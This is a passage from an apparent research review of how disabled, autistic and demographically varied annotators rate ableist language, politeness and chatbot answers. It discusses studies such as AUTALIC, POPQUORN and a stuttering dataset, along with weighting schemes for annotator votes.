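Their comfort also depended on who was asking. On a seven-point scale, it averaged 6.28 for disability advocacy organisations, 5.59 for large technology companies, 4.86 for small start-ups and 4.56 for the government. A company might therefore get fuller answers if a disability organisation recruited the raters and kept their names.

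Participants were more comfortable sharing their disability (6.38) than their name (5.14) or contact details (5.00). But they had all disclosed a disability to join the study, which left out people who keep theirs secret. Even in this group, three of the six with ADHD, dyslexia or autism had stronger worries about privacy. One participant, a Black American, called disclosure "an option that we don't take lightly" and feared giving others one more reason to discriminate.

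According to the online summary of Zyskowski and colleagues' study, crowdwork can top up disability benefits, but earning too much can end them. Raters who receive these benefits therefore have a reason to limit their hours, and those who do would supply fewer judgments than a head count suggests.

Privacy law also makes companies cautious. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats health data as a special category that companies may use only on certain grounds, such as the person's explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis when the person depends on the company for income, because they may not feel free to refuse. An anonymous survey like Anthropic's avoids much of this problem. The regulation also allows research with safeguards, so privacy law doesn't fully explain the missing data.

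OpenAI said that for legal reasons it couldn't choose InstructGPT's labellers by demographic group, so it asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. A question like this lets applicants offer knowledge of disability without disclosing that they are disabled, although a confident non-disabled applicant can give the same answer.

Park and colleagues recommend that companies base their time estimates on trials with disabled people using their own assistive technology, avoid strict time limits, and not block people for mistakes. These changes would help people who never disclose a disability. One participant, who had failed out of college, described a lasting fear of failure, and a rater with that fear may leave after a single automated rejection.

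### Employers that seek out disabled annotators

Some employers seek out disabled people for data work. Axios' *Neurodivergent workers' AI edge* (2024) describes Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company that labels data for the US government and employs neurodivergent workers. Axios cites an estimate that 40% of neurodivergent American adults are unemployed, so such a company has many capable applicants.

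In China, a disability charity founded Zhide, a social enterprise that employed 80 annotators in five offices when the news site Sixth Tone visited. Staff in its accessible Shanghai office were labelling text for a major technology company's AI launch. Another Sixth Tone article, *In Training Machines, China's Disabled Find New Hope, Old Woes*, follows a disabled man named Guo, who had lost a telemarketing job in under a month and never kept any job longer than six months before he saw another disabled person's advertisement for full-time annotation work.

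Besides goodwill, companies have legal and commercial reasons to hire disabled people for annotation. The Chinese government requires firms to employ a quota of disabled people, and annotation programmes help them meet it, according to Semafor's *The hidden army of workers in China influencing how AI is built*. *Assisting Technology*, a thesis on disabled data workers in China, describes an organisation run by disabled people that outperformed its non-disabled competitors and became the only annotation contractor for a major AI company. Its workers had to interpret unclear sounds and requests without context from a voice assistant, which is work that rewards a stable team. Part of the organisation's advantage may come from discrimination elsewhere, since people with few other job offers are less likely to leave.

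These examples show that disabled people can do data work well when an employer plans for them. They are less informative about rating chatbots, because labelling a voice command is different from judging whether an answer is condescending. A team hired to apply a client's categories may also have little chance to say that the categories are wrong.

### Who writes the guidelines

The clearest evidence on that last point comes from recordings of people who stutter, which speech recognition companies need labelled to show where and how the speaker stuttered. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026) lists eight major datasets of such recordings. People who stutter labelled only one, a corrected subset of an earlier dataset, and a researcher who stutters helped review another. Otherwise, Tang and colleagues write, people who stutter have mostly supplied their voices and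 had minimal influence on the labelling guidelines.

The labels in Sep-28k, the largest English dataset of stuttered speech, are poor. Trained annotators, who apparently didn't stutter themselves, labelled more than 28,000 three-second podcast clips. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.62 for repeated words, but only 0.25 for blocks, where the speaker gets stuck, and 0.11 for stretched sounds. When researchers who stutter reviewed 2,621 of the clips, they changed the labels on more than a quarter, often because the annotators had marked ordinary pauses and fillers as stuttering. Filtering by agreement would have been useless or harmful here, because it would have favoured annotators who made the same mistake.

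Tang and colleagues wanted people who stutter to shape the labeling guidelines from the start. They first reviewed existing labels and interviewed two AI professionals who stutter. They then tested draft guidelines with three such professionals and revised them with two speech therapists. Finally, four people who stutter reviewed the labels on recordings of their own speech. The resulting guidelines cover breathing and silence because participants used changes in breathing to tell one kind of stutter from another. Developers often trim breaths and silences from recordings before training a model.

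The study is small, and Tang and colleagues don't claim that lived experience is enough to decide every label. People who stutter and experienced therapists often heard the same speech differently, and speakers' own sense of what had happened didn't always match the labels on their recordings. Sound alone may not contain enough information to determine the right label. The closest parallel for chatbot ratings would be to involve disabled people in defining "helpful" or "condescending" before rating starts, and to keep their disagreements in the data.

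## Do disabled and autistic raters judge harmful language differently?

In the most direct comparison available, disabled Americans rated ableist comments about one point higher on a ten-point scale than non-disabled Americans did. The comments came from social media, not chatbots. The evidence on autistic raters is weaker because the main dataset had only nine annotators and autistic people often disagree with each other about the same sentence.

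### A one-point gap on ableist comments

*Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* had 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people rate comments from a set of 200, of which 175 were ableist. The other 25 either had nothing to do with disability or described the writer's own experience of it. Each person scored up to ten comments for toxicity (how hostile an atmosphere the comment creates) and ableism (how far it carries prejudice or stereotypes about disabled people), both on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers also ran the same comments through four chatbot models from 2024 and three toxicity classifiers, programs that websites use to find abusive posts.

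| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Toxicity of other comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.55 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.44 | 2.25 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.06 | 3.21 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 8.23 | 2.53 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.97 | 2.61 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
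| OpenAI classifier | 4.03 | – | 2.21 | – |
| Azure classifier | 3.39 | – | 1.34 | – |
| Perspective classifier | 3.34 | – | 1.90 | – |

The two groups barely differed on the 25 other comments. That makes it less likely that disabled raters simply rated everything higher, although 25 comments is a small sample.

The effect sizes (r) were 0.24 for toxicity and 0.28 for ableism. Researchers usually call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium. A gap of this size can still change many decisions. Suppose a website hides comments with an average toxicity rating of 7 or more. If the averages roughly follow a bell curve, the site would hide about half of the ableist comments using disabled people's ratings, but only about a third using non-disabled people's.

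The statistical test compared the groups comment by comment, so its sample was the comments, not the people. A few unusually lenient people among the 60 could in principle have produced the gap, but this is unlikely. Even if people's personal averages had a standard deviation of 2 points, which is a lot on this scale, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be:

2 × √(1/130 + 1/60) ≈ 0.31

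The toxicity gap of 1.06 is more than three times that.

Disabled raters scored only the ableist comments as more toxic than non-disabled raters did, so the average toxicity gap between ableist and other comments was 4.52 points for disabled raters and 3.57 for non-disabled raters. This gap could matter in preference data, because a rater who scores every answer a point higher still picks the same one, but a rater who scores only some answers higher may not. If disabled raters judged chatbot answers the same way, they would reject a condescending answer more consistently. This is a guess, since the study didn't ask anyone to choose between two comments.

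### Where the comments came from

The researchers found most of the ableist comments by searching Twitter and Reddit for posts in which disabled people called a remark offensive, and they added first-hand accounts from academic papers. Disabled people had therefore objected to much of this material before the raters saw it, so a gap in this direction is not very surprising. Some studies of race and gender have reported a similar gap for in-group raters. The search was also unlikely to find remarks that bother non-disabled people but not disabled people.

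One comment in the set hints that such remarks exist. Its writer pointed out, in capital letters, that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled raters gave the comment 1.33 for ableism because it defends people with dwarfism. Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama 6.0, apparently in reaction to the slur. Some non-disabled raters may also have reacted to the slur, but on average their ableism scores for the 25 non-ableist comments matched those of disabled raters.

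About two-thirds of the ableist comments (113) were implicit: patronising or prying, but not openly hostile. Disabled people's ratings differed most from the models' on these comments. Disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average toxicity score of 9.67, and GPT-4 gave it 3.80. A compliment to a blind person on dressing well "even though you can't see" got 8.40 from disabled raters and 2.60 from Gemini. These examples compare disabled people with models, so they don't show whether non-disabled people missed the insult too. On toxicity overall, though, GPT-4's and Claude's ratings were statistically indistinguishable from non-disabled people's and significantly lower than disabled people's.

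High scores for harm did not always come with harsh explanations. In one comment, the speaker prayed for God to take away someone's wheelchair. Gemini called it "extremely malicious", while a disabled participant thought that people who say this may not realise that someone can need a wheelchair permanently. Another participant wrote that a question isn't offensive if the person asking sincerely wants to understand. A company that collected only the scores from 1 to 10 couldn't tell whether a participant thought the speaker meant to hurt someone or only that the comment was hurtful.

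The researchers recruited all the participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. All of them lived in the United States and spoke fluent English, and most were White. The researchers also pooled people with very different disabilities, so the averages don't show whether blind people judge remarks about blindness more harshly than wheelchair users do. They asked everyone to imagine a disabled person reading each comment, which spared people some distress but meant that non-disabled participants were partly guessing how someone else would feel.

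### Disabled raters in the United States and India

A follow-up study, *Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025), tested whether disabled people in another country would give similar ratings. It collected ratings of 100 of the comments, 85 of them ableist, from 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India, this time on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Rating | United States | India | Gap |
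|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of ableist comments | 6.55 | 7.13 | 0.58 |
| Ableism of ableist comments | 6.47 | 6.97 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity of other comments | 1.58 | 2.64 | 1.06 |
| Ableism of other comments | 1.12 | 2.43 | 1.31 |

Indian participants gave higher scores throughout, and the gap was about twice as large on non-ableist comments as on ableist ones. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern between disabled and non-disabled Americans, where the gap appeared only on ableist comments. The Indian participants may have tended to use higher numbers, or they may have seen something objectionable in comments that the researchers had classed as harmless. With only 15 such comments, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

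The participants' written explanations suggest the opposite of their scores. Phutane and Vashistha found that Indian participants were more tolerant of ableist comments, paid more attention to the speaker's intention and relationship to the disabled person, and often wanted to educate the speaker. They also connected ableism with gender, caste and class. Americans were more likely to object to "inspiration porn", which is praising disabled people for ordinary activities. The two groups' toxicity scores were only moderately correlated (0.51, where 1 would mean identical rankings). A company that recruited disabled raters only in the United States would therefore get a partly American view of what insults a disabled person.

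The comparison with AI models also changed. In the earlier study, three of the four chatbot models rated ableist comments as significantly less toxic than disabled people did. In the follow-up, which used newer versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude but kept Llama 3.1, all four rated ableist comments as more toxic and more ableist than disabled Americans did. Gemini's average ableism score for these comments was 9.32, compared with 6.47 from disabled Americans. Four models built in India rated toxicity lower than disabled Indians did. The two studies used slightly different scales and comments, but the shift is large enough to show that claims that "AI underrates ableism" can quickly go out of date.

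### Disabled people judging corrections

Raters of chatbots judge whole answers, in which condescension may build up over several sentences. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) comes closer to this setting. For the study, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote short stories about disabled characters at work or finishing a task. Each of 110 disabled people read a story about a character with a disability like their own, marked the ableist phrases, explained the problem and rewrote the sentence. All 110 had a university degree and some training or coursework on diversity or disability.

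Even these fairly similar people often disagreed. Smith and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. Agreement was highest for the story about intellectual or learning disability (0.396) and lowest for the stories about autism (0.180) and reduced mobility (0.175). In one story, a blind character called Emily feels "a sense of accomplishment" when her coffee is ready. A third of participants found that sentence ableist because it treats making coffee as an achievement.

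The researchers next built one "human" set of corrections for each story. They included every phrase that at least two people had marked for a similar reason. GPT-4o condensed the explanations and rewrites into a first draft, which the researchers edited line by line against the original answers. GPT-4o also produced a second set of corrections from scratch. Just over 100 other disabled people then judged both sets, believing both came from AI.

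Sentence by sentence, participants agreed with the AI's and the human corrections equally often, 72.3% of the time. But when they had to choose an overall favourite, 43.9% chose the AI's corrections, 23.4% chose the human ones and 32.7% had no preference. They found the AI's version clearer and more consistent. They found the human version warmer and closer to real experience but wordy, and its rewrites didn't always fix the problem the explanation identified. Some also complained that the AI went too far. One participant in the Deaf group thought that removing the mention of deafness had made the story poorer.

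The preference for the AI version should not be taken to mean that disabled people have worse judgment, because the human version combined the work of several people, which tends to make text less coherent. One disabled editor working alone might have done better. GPT-4o also helped draft the human version, so the comparison was not purely between people and AI. Because no non-disabled people wrote or judged corrections, we can't tell from the study whether they would have chosen differently. The study does show that people can clearly prefer one whole text over another despite equal accuracy on individual sentences, so ratings of single comments may not predict choices between chatbot answers.

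### Nine annotators and 2,400 sentences about autism

*AUTALIC*, the main source of labels on prejudice against autistic people, contains 2,400 sentences from Reddit that use words such as "autistic" or "Aspergers", each with the sentences before and after it. Many of the sentences came from forums where autistic people talk to each other. Nine student volunteers, in three teams of three, each labelled 800 sentences, so every sentence got three labels.

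The volunteers first took an online training session that covered the history of prejudice against autistic people and presented autism as a natural human difference, not a disease or deficit. They also had a glossary that they could edit as they worked. They labeled each sentence "ableist", "not ableist" or "needs more context". The last label also covered sentences unrelated to autism. They could change earlier labels if their understanding changed.

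Of the 7,200 labels, 1,023 were "ableist", and a majority of annotators called 242 sentences (10%) ableist. Each of those sentences had two or three "ableist" labels, so together they account for between 484 and 726 of the 1,023. The remaining 297 to 539 labels each belong to a different sentence, which one annotator found ableist and the other two did not. So more sentences were called ableist by a single annotator than by a majority.

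Agreement among the raters was low, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.25. The researchers examined 100 of the most disputed posts and found medical language or stereotypes in 48, and many needed more context than the neighbouring sentences gave. One disputed sentence used a "functioning label", a phrase like "high-functioning" that sorts autistic people by how capable they seem. Many autistic activists reject these labels, but if the writer was an autistic person asking for advice, marking the sentence as ableist could lead a website to censor someone it should protect. The dataset records such sentences as not ableist.

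Readers can't tell from the released data whether the lone objections came mostly from the neurodivergent annotators, of whom there were at least three. The researchers released every individual label but removed the link to each annotator's identity to protect privacy, because even a few personal details could have identified someone on such a small team.

The annotators who took longer to finish agreed less with the others (a correlation of −0.64). The researchers think those who finished soon after the training remembered it better. This is plausible, but nine people are too few to rule out other explanations. Slower annotators may also have thought harder about difficult cases, or differed from the rest in some way that affected both their speed and their views. If so, a company that required quick work and high agreement would exclude the same people on both counts.

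### What discussion changed

In *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief*, Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues (2025) studied how a different team of six annotators, four of them neurodivergent, labeled sentences about autism from Twitter and Reddit. An autistic researcher led the study. After each round, the annotators discussed the sentences they had disagreed on, and the researchers revised the labels.

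In the first round, annotators had to separate explicit from implicit ableism, and their agreement score was about −0.3, worse than chance. It rose to about 0.2 in the second round, after the researchers added an "unrelated" label. A third version separated remarks against autistic people from remarks against disabled people in general, but agreement barely improved. Annotators couldn't agree, for instance, on which group a common slur for people with intellectual disabilities was aimed at. Agreement became moderate in the fourth round, when the researchers dropped both distinctions and asked only whether a sentence was anti-autistic.

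The discussions showed that the annotators had been answering different questions. Some tried to work out who was speaking, because an autistic person can use a word that would be an insult from someone else. Others looked for slurs, or asked how much damage the sentence could do. They also disagreed about the word "atypical". Some thought it was explicitly anti-autistic because it treats other people's brains as the norm, while others thought it was only implicitly so because the sentence contained no slur. After discussion, the annotators changed the label of one such sentence from implicitly to explicitly ableist.

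It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better understanding. The annotators got new sentences in each round so they couldn't memorise the answers, but the later sentences may have been easier. Fewer labels also leave fewer ways to disagree, although the researchers converted all the scores to yes or no to make the comparison fairer. Group pressure may also have played a part, since discussion can produce agreement without making the labels more accurate. When labelling together, annotators felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" and preferred to call it "unrelated".

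The team also showed raters two sentences side by side and asked which was more ableist. This took twice as long as using a scale and produced the lowest agreement of all the methods. Chatbot raters make a similar comparison when they choose between two answers. The team tried the method only once, with six people, so the result may not carry over to chatbots, but it is a reason not to assume that comparisons make subjective judgments easier.

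Rizvi and colleagues worry that majority voting will favour non-autistic annotators whenever they outnumber autistic ones and notice less of the prejudice. Discussion doesn't fully solve this, since the larger group can also win the argument. Another option is to give some annotators' votes more weight.

### How weighted votes work

Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, a paper mainly about AI imitations of autistic writing, use AUTALIC labels weighted in this way. The weights depend on three tests that the nine annotators took:

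- The Autism-Spectrum Quotient measures autistic traits with 50 statements such as "I often notice small sounds when others do not."
- The Societal Attitudes Toward Autism scale measures acceptance. One of its 26 items is "People with autism should not have children."
- The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words when autism shares a key with pleasant words, compared with when it shares one with unpleasant words. A large difference in speed counts as implicit bias.

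The method rescales each test so that the lowest score among the annotators becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then flips the third test, so that a high number means little bias. An annotator's trust score, R, is the average of the three:

R = (traits + acceptance + low bias) / 3

Each annotator's weight, W, is their R divided by the average R of their team, so the average weight in each team is 1. The nine annotators' weights ranged from 0.881 to 1.168. A sentence's final score is the weighted average of its labels, where "ableist" counts as 1 and any other label counts as 0.

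Suppose that in the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, Chloe is autistic. The three read the sentence "He's doing so well, you'd never know he was autistic." Chloe calls it ableist because it treats looking non-autistic as success. Ana and Ben think it is a compliment. The numbers below are invented.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic traits | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Acceptance | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
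| Low implicit bias | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Trust score (R) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Weight (W) | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.14 |
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only one of three annotators (0.33) objected, so by majority vote the sentence is not ableist. Weighting the votes raises the score to 1.14 / 3 = 0.38, which doesn't change the result if a sentence needs more than 0.5 to count as ableist.

With three votes and weights in this range, one annotator can never outvote two. That would take a weight above 1.5, and the highest real weight, 1.168, gives a lone objection a score of only 0.39. With a lower cut-off of 0.35, Chloe's lone objection would count, but Ana's (0.32) and Ben's (0.30) would not. The weights did change the results slightly, so the labelling presumably used a different cut-off or a third label value, or some sentences were missing a vote.

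### How little the weights changed

To see what the weighting did, the researchers compared how well AI models agreed with the weighted and the unweighted labels. Kappa changed by only 0.012 on average, while the kappas between pairs of human annotators differed by as much as 0.32. The weighted labels were slightly stricter, and the models agreed with them slightly less. A change in the models' agreement shows only that the new labels are different, not that they are better.

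The researchers then tried other ways of setting the weights. Using only the implicit bias test also made the labels stricter. Giving more weight to annotators whose scores varied more had the same effect, although that rule doesn't depend on their attitudes or on whether they are autistic. Using only the acceptance scale made the labels less strict, because the annotators who expressed the most accepting attitudes called fewer sentences ableist. Using only autistic traits made no significant difference (p = 0.651).

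That last result is awkward for a method meant to give autistic people more say, because the trait test is the only one of the three that has anything to do with being autistic, and by itself it changed almost nothing. But the result doesn't show that autistic people judge such sentences like everyone else. Only three annotators were in the group that the researchers treated as autistic, and they agreed too little with each other (a kappa of 0.208) to represent a single autistic point of view, if there is one. Two other autistic adults gave different labels to 52 of 100 sentences from the dataset.

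The annotator who showed the most implicit bias on the tests gave 99.3% of items a "non-neutral" label. If "neutral" means "not ableist" and this person labelled all 800 sentences, that is about 794 labels, nearly half of the dataset's 1,618 labels other than "not ableist". At least 199 of them must have been "ableist", because all nine annotators together used "needs more context" only 595 times. So a good share of the lone objections in AUTALIC may come from one person who objected to nearly everything, rather than from autistic annotators noticing what others missed.

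The weighting did little to reduce this annotator's influence. No weight was below 0.881, so the person's vote still counted at least 88% as much as an average one. A simple check for people who give almost every sentence the same kind of label would have found the problem without a test of attitudes.

### Expertise or approved attitudes?

An extreme example shows the case for weighting annotators' votes. An annotator who agrees that autistic people shouldn't have children is a poor judge of whether a sentence expressing that view is prejudiced, and counting their vote equally lets their prejudice affect the label. An autistic annotator, meanwhile, may know from experience how a remark is usually meant. The researchers found that when AI models flagged words like "aspie", which some autistic people use for themselves, autistic annotators often saw nothing wrong.

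The objection is that the method may partly determine its own result. If annotators get more weight for holding approved attitudes, the final labels will lean towards those attitudes and won't be independent evidence of what is ableist. The problem is greatest for sentences on which autistic people disagree, such as those that use medical language. An autistic person who thinks of autism as a disorder could get a lower acceptance score and so have less say over whether that view is offensive. All nine annotators had also been taught to see autism as a difference and not a disease, so their training had partly shaped the labels before anyone took a test.

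Rizvi and colleagues reply that a reliable annotator must be autistic, but that being autistic is not enough. They argue that a good reference needs all three tests, because one measures autistic traits, one stated attitudes and one unstated bias. They also point out that every version of the weights ranked the AI models in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.94, so their main conclusions don't depend on the choice of weights.

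Rewarding acceptance made the labels more permissive, not stricter, which rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the method just rewards people for finding more ableism. The stable ranking is also a fair defence of the paper's conclusions about AI models, but it does little to justify the weights. If every version gives nearly the same ranking, there is little reason to prefer a complicated one to a plain vote.

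The researchers also found that AI models agreed slightly more with the annotators who had high trust scores than with the autistic group, by a kappa of 0.012, and they take this as direct support for combining the tests. This is less convincing than their other evidence because the models did badly at the task and often reacted to single words instead of meaning. A better test would be to have a new group of autistic people, chosen without regard to their attitudes, label the same sentences, and then check whether the weighted labels match theirs more closely than the majority vote does.

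The tests add more uncertainty. Each annotator took them only once, although their developers recommend repeating them for a reliable result. The trait test measures traits that clinicians associate with autism, not knowledge of what autistic people find insulting. Rescaling can also exaggerate small differences, because the lowest acceptance score becomes 0 and the highest 1 even if all nine annotators score nearly the same. Because each weight depends on the team's average, the same person could count for more than one vote in one team and less than one in another.

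Whether a company should use such weights depends on which of Coyne's three views of raters it holds. If raters supply evidence, it makes sense to trust some more than others, as long as separate evidence shows that those raters are right more often. If raters have authority as a sample of the public or of autistic people, a test of their attitudes is much harder to justify, because it lets the company choose which members of the group count. The company could instead report autistic and non-autistic people's labels separately to keep the disagreement visible, if it had recruited enough autistic people to protect their privacy.

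## Does a rater's background change judgments of tone and helpfulness?

The available research on how background affects judgments of tone covers gender, race, age, education and politics, so it applies to disability only by analogy. On average, groups of raters differ slightly, and much less than people within each group do. Researchers have rarely compared how different groups judge which chatbot answer is more helpful.

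### Politeness and offence

Pei and Jurgens made the broadest comparison in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 Americans who matched the country's mix of sex, age and race. Each person did one of four tasks: 506 rated the politeness of office emails, 262 rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, 459 answered questions about a passage, and 257 rewrote emails to sound more polite.

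Both rating scales ran from 1 to 5. The table gives the average difference in points for the same email or comment, with the other traits held constant. Chance could easily explain the differences in brackets.

| Group | Compared with | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Asian | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| White | Asian | +0.06 | −0.10 |
| Hispanic or Latino | Asian | (+0.06) | −0.41 |
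| Women | Men | −0.04 | (−0.02) |
| Non-binary | Men | (−0.05) | −0.24 |
| Aged 60–64 | Aged 18–25 | +0.25 | +0.31 |
| College degree | High school | −0.15 | (−0.02) |
| Graduate degree | High school | −0.14 | (+0.05) |

These gaps are small. A difference of 0.19 is roughly what would result if one in five Black raters scored each email one point higher than Asian raters did, and the other four gave the same scores as Asian raters.

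Black raters and people in their early sixties gave higher scores on both scales. They may have found the emails more courteous and the comments ruder, or they may just use the upper end of a scale more. This habit would not affect preference data. It doesn't explain the education gap, because people with degrees gave lower scores to the emails but not to the comments.

Some of the differences are also less certain than they look. The statistical model allowed for differences between emails, but not for the fact that each person rated about 50 of them. Some people are generous to every email, so 50 ratings from one person contain less information than one rating each from 50 people. If raters' personal habits account for a tenth of the remaining variation, the margins of error should be wider by a factor of:

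√(1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 2.4

With margins that wide, the politeness gaps by education and between Black and Asian raters would still be statistically significant, but the politeness gap between women and men and the offensiveness gap between Black and Asian raters would not.

On the reading questions, people with graduate degrees matched the official answers slightly better than people who had finished only high school, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap like this mostly reflects skill and schooling rather than taste. But Pei and Jurgens checked 50 responses that didn't fully match, and in eight of them the crowdworkers were right and the official answer was wrong. They published no comparison between groups for the rewriting task.

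POPQUORN has no published results on raters' politics. According to *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023), 63% of the raters behind the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of posts rated for offensiveness, were liberal and 20% were conservative. Earlier research had closely linked raters' beliefs to their toxicity ratings, so a mostly liberal pool could bias the labels.

### What raters of chatbot answers disagree about

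Office emails differ a lot from chatbot answers, but *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined ratings of chatbot answers themselves. It used two datasets, MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of answers and four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs and three to five raters per pair. Raters favoured opposite answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after excluding pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference.

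The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and recorded the likely causes. A disagreement could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%. The table omits two categories, "safety" (16% in MultiPref, 0% in HelpSteer2) and "capabilities" (4% in both).

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
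| Request with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| One answer refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |

In one typical case, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. Neither was wrong, and a rater's choice depended on how much they wanted to read. MultiPref includes prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, which probably explains why disagreements over how to refuse appear only in that dataset.

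The researchers tried to detect these disputes with ordinary reward models, but the gap between two answers' scores predicted strong disagreement among raters slightly worse than chance. Training a chatbot on such scores would push it toward the long answer about necklaces, or the short one, as strongly as toward a correct answer over a wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues found that people differ over length, but they didn't compare groups of raters, so their results don't show whether older people, women or disabled people tend to prefer longer or shorter responses.

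The form of the question can also affect judgments. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students on a graduate computer science course judge chatbot replies twice, once by scoring each reply from 1 to 5 and once by picking the better of two. A student's scores and picks gave the same result only 60% of the time, while two different students' picks matched 59% of the time. After correction for chance, students were somewhat more consistent with themselves (a kappa of 0.50) than with each other (0.40).

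The students disagreed about mostly different conversations in the two formats. Part of this is noise, because only two students judged each conversation and one careless click could create a disagreement. Still, a company that collected disabled raters' ratings in one format and everyone else's in another could easily mistake an effect of the format for an effect of disability.

### How little demographic categories explain

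A difference between two groups' average ratings may not help predict how one person will rate. Treating what is true of a group on average as true of each member is called the "ecological fallacy". In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict how each of 5,002 Americans would label online comments for toxicity. The models learned each person's habits from some of their labels, and adding the person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve the predictions. Shuffling people into random groups worked about as well. For women, accuracy on a 100-point measure was 62.3 with the true groups and 62.4 with the random ones.

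That was a demanding test for demographics, since the models already had each person's past labels. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) also tested models on raters they had never seen. It used 147,648 labels from five tasks, including POPQUORN's politeness and offensiveness ratings, and both of POPQUORN's creators worked on the study. For familiar raters, adding age, gender, race and education improved predictions a little, and adding an ID number for the individual helped far more. For new raters, the demographic details didn't help at all. The small gain for familiar raters came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so the model could use it to identify them individually.

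This is compatible with the POPQUORN averages, because a group difference of a fifth of a point rarely changes the score a person is most likely to give an email.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, measured the share of variation directly in eight safety datasets. Their statistical model splits each rating into four parts:

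rating = overall average + rater's strictness + item's severity + remainder

Gender, age and, where available, ethnicity explained about 5% of the variation in raters' strictness on average. The figure was 2.7% in PRISM and 7.4% in the larger version of DICES, the two datasets of chatbot conversations. Removing 5% of the variance narrows the typical spread between raters by only 2.5%. Still, adding demographics to the model improved its fit significantly in six of the eight datasets, so the differences are mostly real, though small.

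Two other studies address the question indirectly, by looking at which raters' labels AI models match. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) examined 219,359 labels for offensive language and hate speech. Gender, ethnicity and the choice of dataset together explained almost none of the variation in agreement between model and rater, scoring 0.015 where 0 means no explanatory power. The score rose to 0.213 when the analysis also included the difficulty of the text, the rater's general sensitivity, the rater's agreement with their own group and the label they gave.

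These additions didn't eliminate the demographic gaps. The estimated gaps between Black and White raters and between women and men grew, while the gap between Asian and White raters shrank. Controlling for sensitivity to offence is also debatable. If members of a group are more sensitive because of what they have lived through, that sensitivity is part of the group difference, and controlling for it hides some of what the researchers set out to measure.

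Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* that disagreement among raters predicted a model's agreement with a rater far better than gender, race or education did. The models agreed more with White raters on POPQUORN's tasks and more with non-White raters on another dataset. The largest demographic gaps were only about five percentage points, and the researchers concluded that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern.

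They divided raters into White and non-White, and those categories may be too broad to support that conclusion. In POPQUORN, Black raters scored comments 0.29 points more offensive than White raters did, and Hispanic raters scored them 0.30 points less offensive. If those two groups were combined in equal numbers, the difference from White raters would almost disappear. "Disabled" is at least as broad a category as "non-White", and opposite preferences within it could cancel out in the same way.

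### Why a small share can hide a large gap

The share of variation explained depends on the size of the group as well as the size of the gap. If a group makes up a proportion p of the raters and differs from everyone else by d standard deviations, the share it explains is roughly:

p × (1 − p) × d²

Suppose disabled people are 16% of raters and their ratings differ from other raters' by half a standard deviation on average, which researchers usually call a medium effect. The formula gives 0.16 × 0.84 × 0.25, so disability explains 3.4% of the variation. If autistic people are 1% of raters and differ by a full standard deviation, being autistic explains 1%. A company that dropped every trait explaining less than 5% would drop both, even though a majority vote could be regularly overruling these raters.

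A measure of general strictness also misses people who object only to certain content. The one-point gap between disabled and non-disabled Americans, for example, appeared only on ableist comments. If 5% of a dataset's items concerned disability, that gap would raise disabled raters' average by 0.05 points.

Saakyan and colleagues looked for disputes over particular items, but only between cultures. They sorted countries into four groups by their answers to a values survey, then counted the items that one group would probably call unsafe and the others safe. In most of the datasets, this was about one item in ten, and the figure fell to about 3% with a stricter cut-off for "probably". Leaving out one group of raters can therefore change the label on a noticeable minority of items, even where background explains little overall.

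### Models that learn which traits matter

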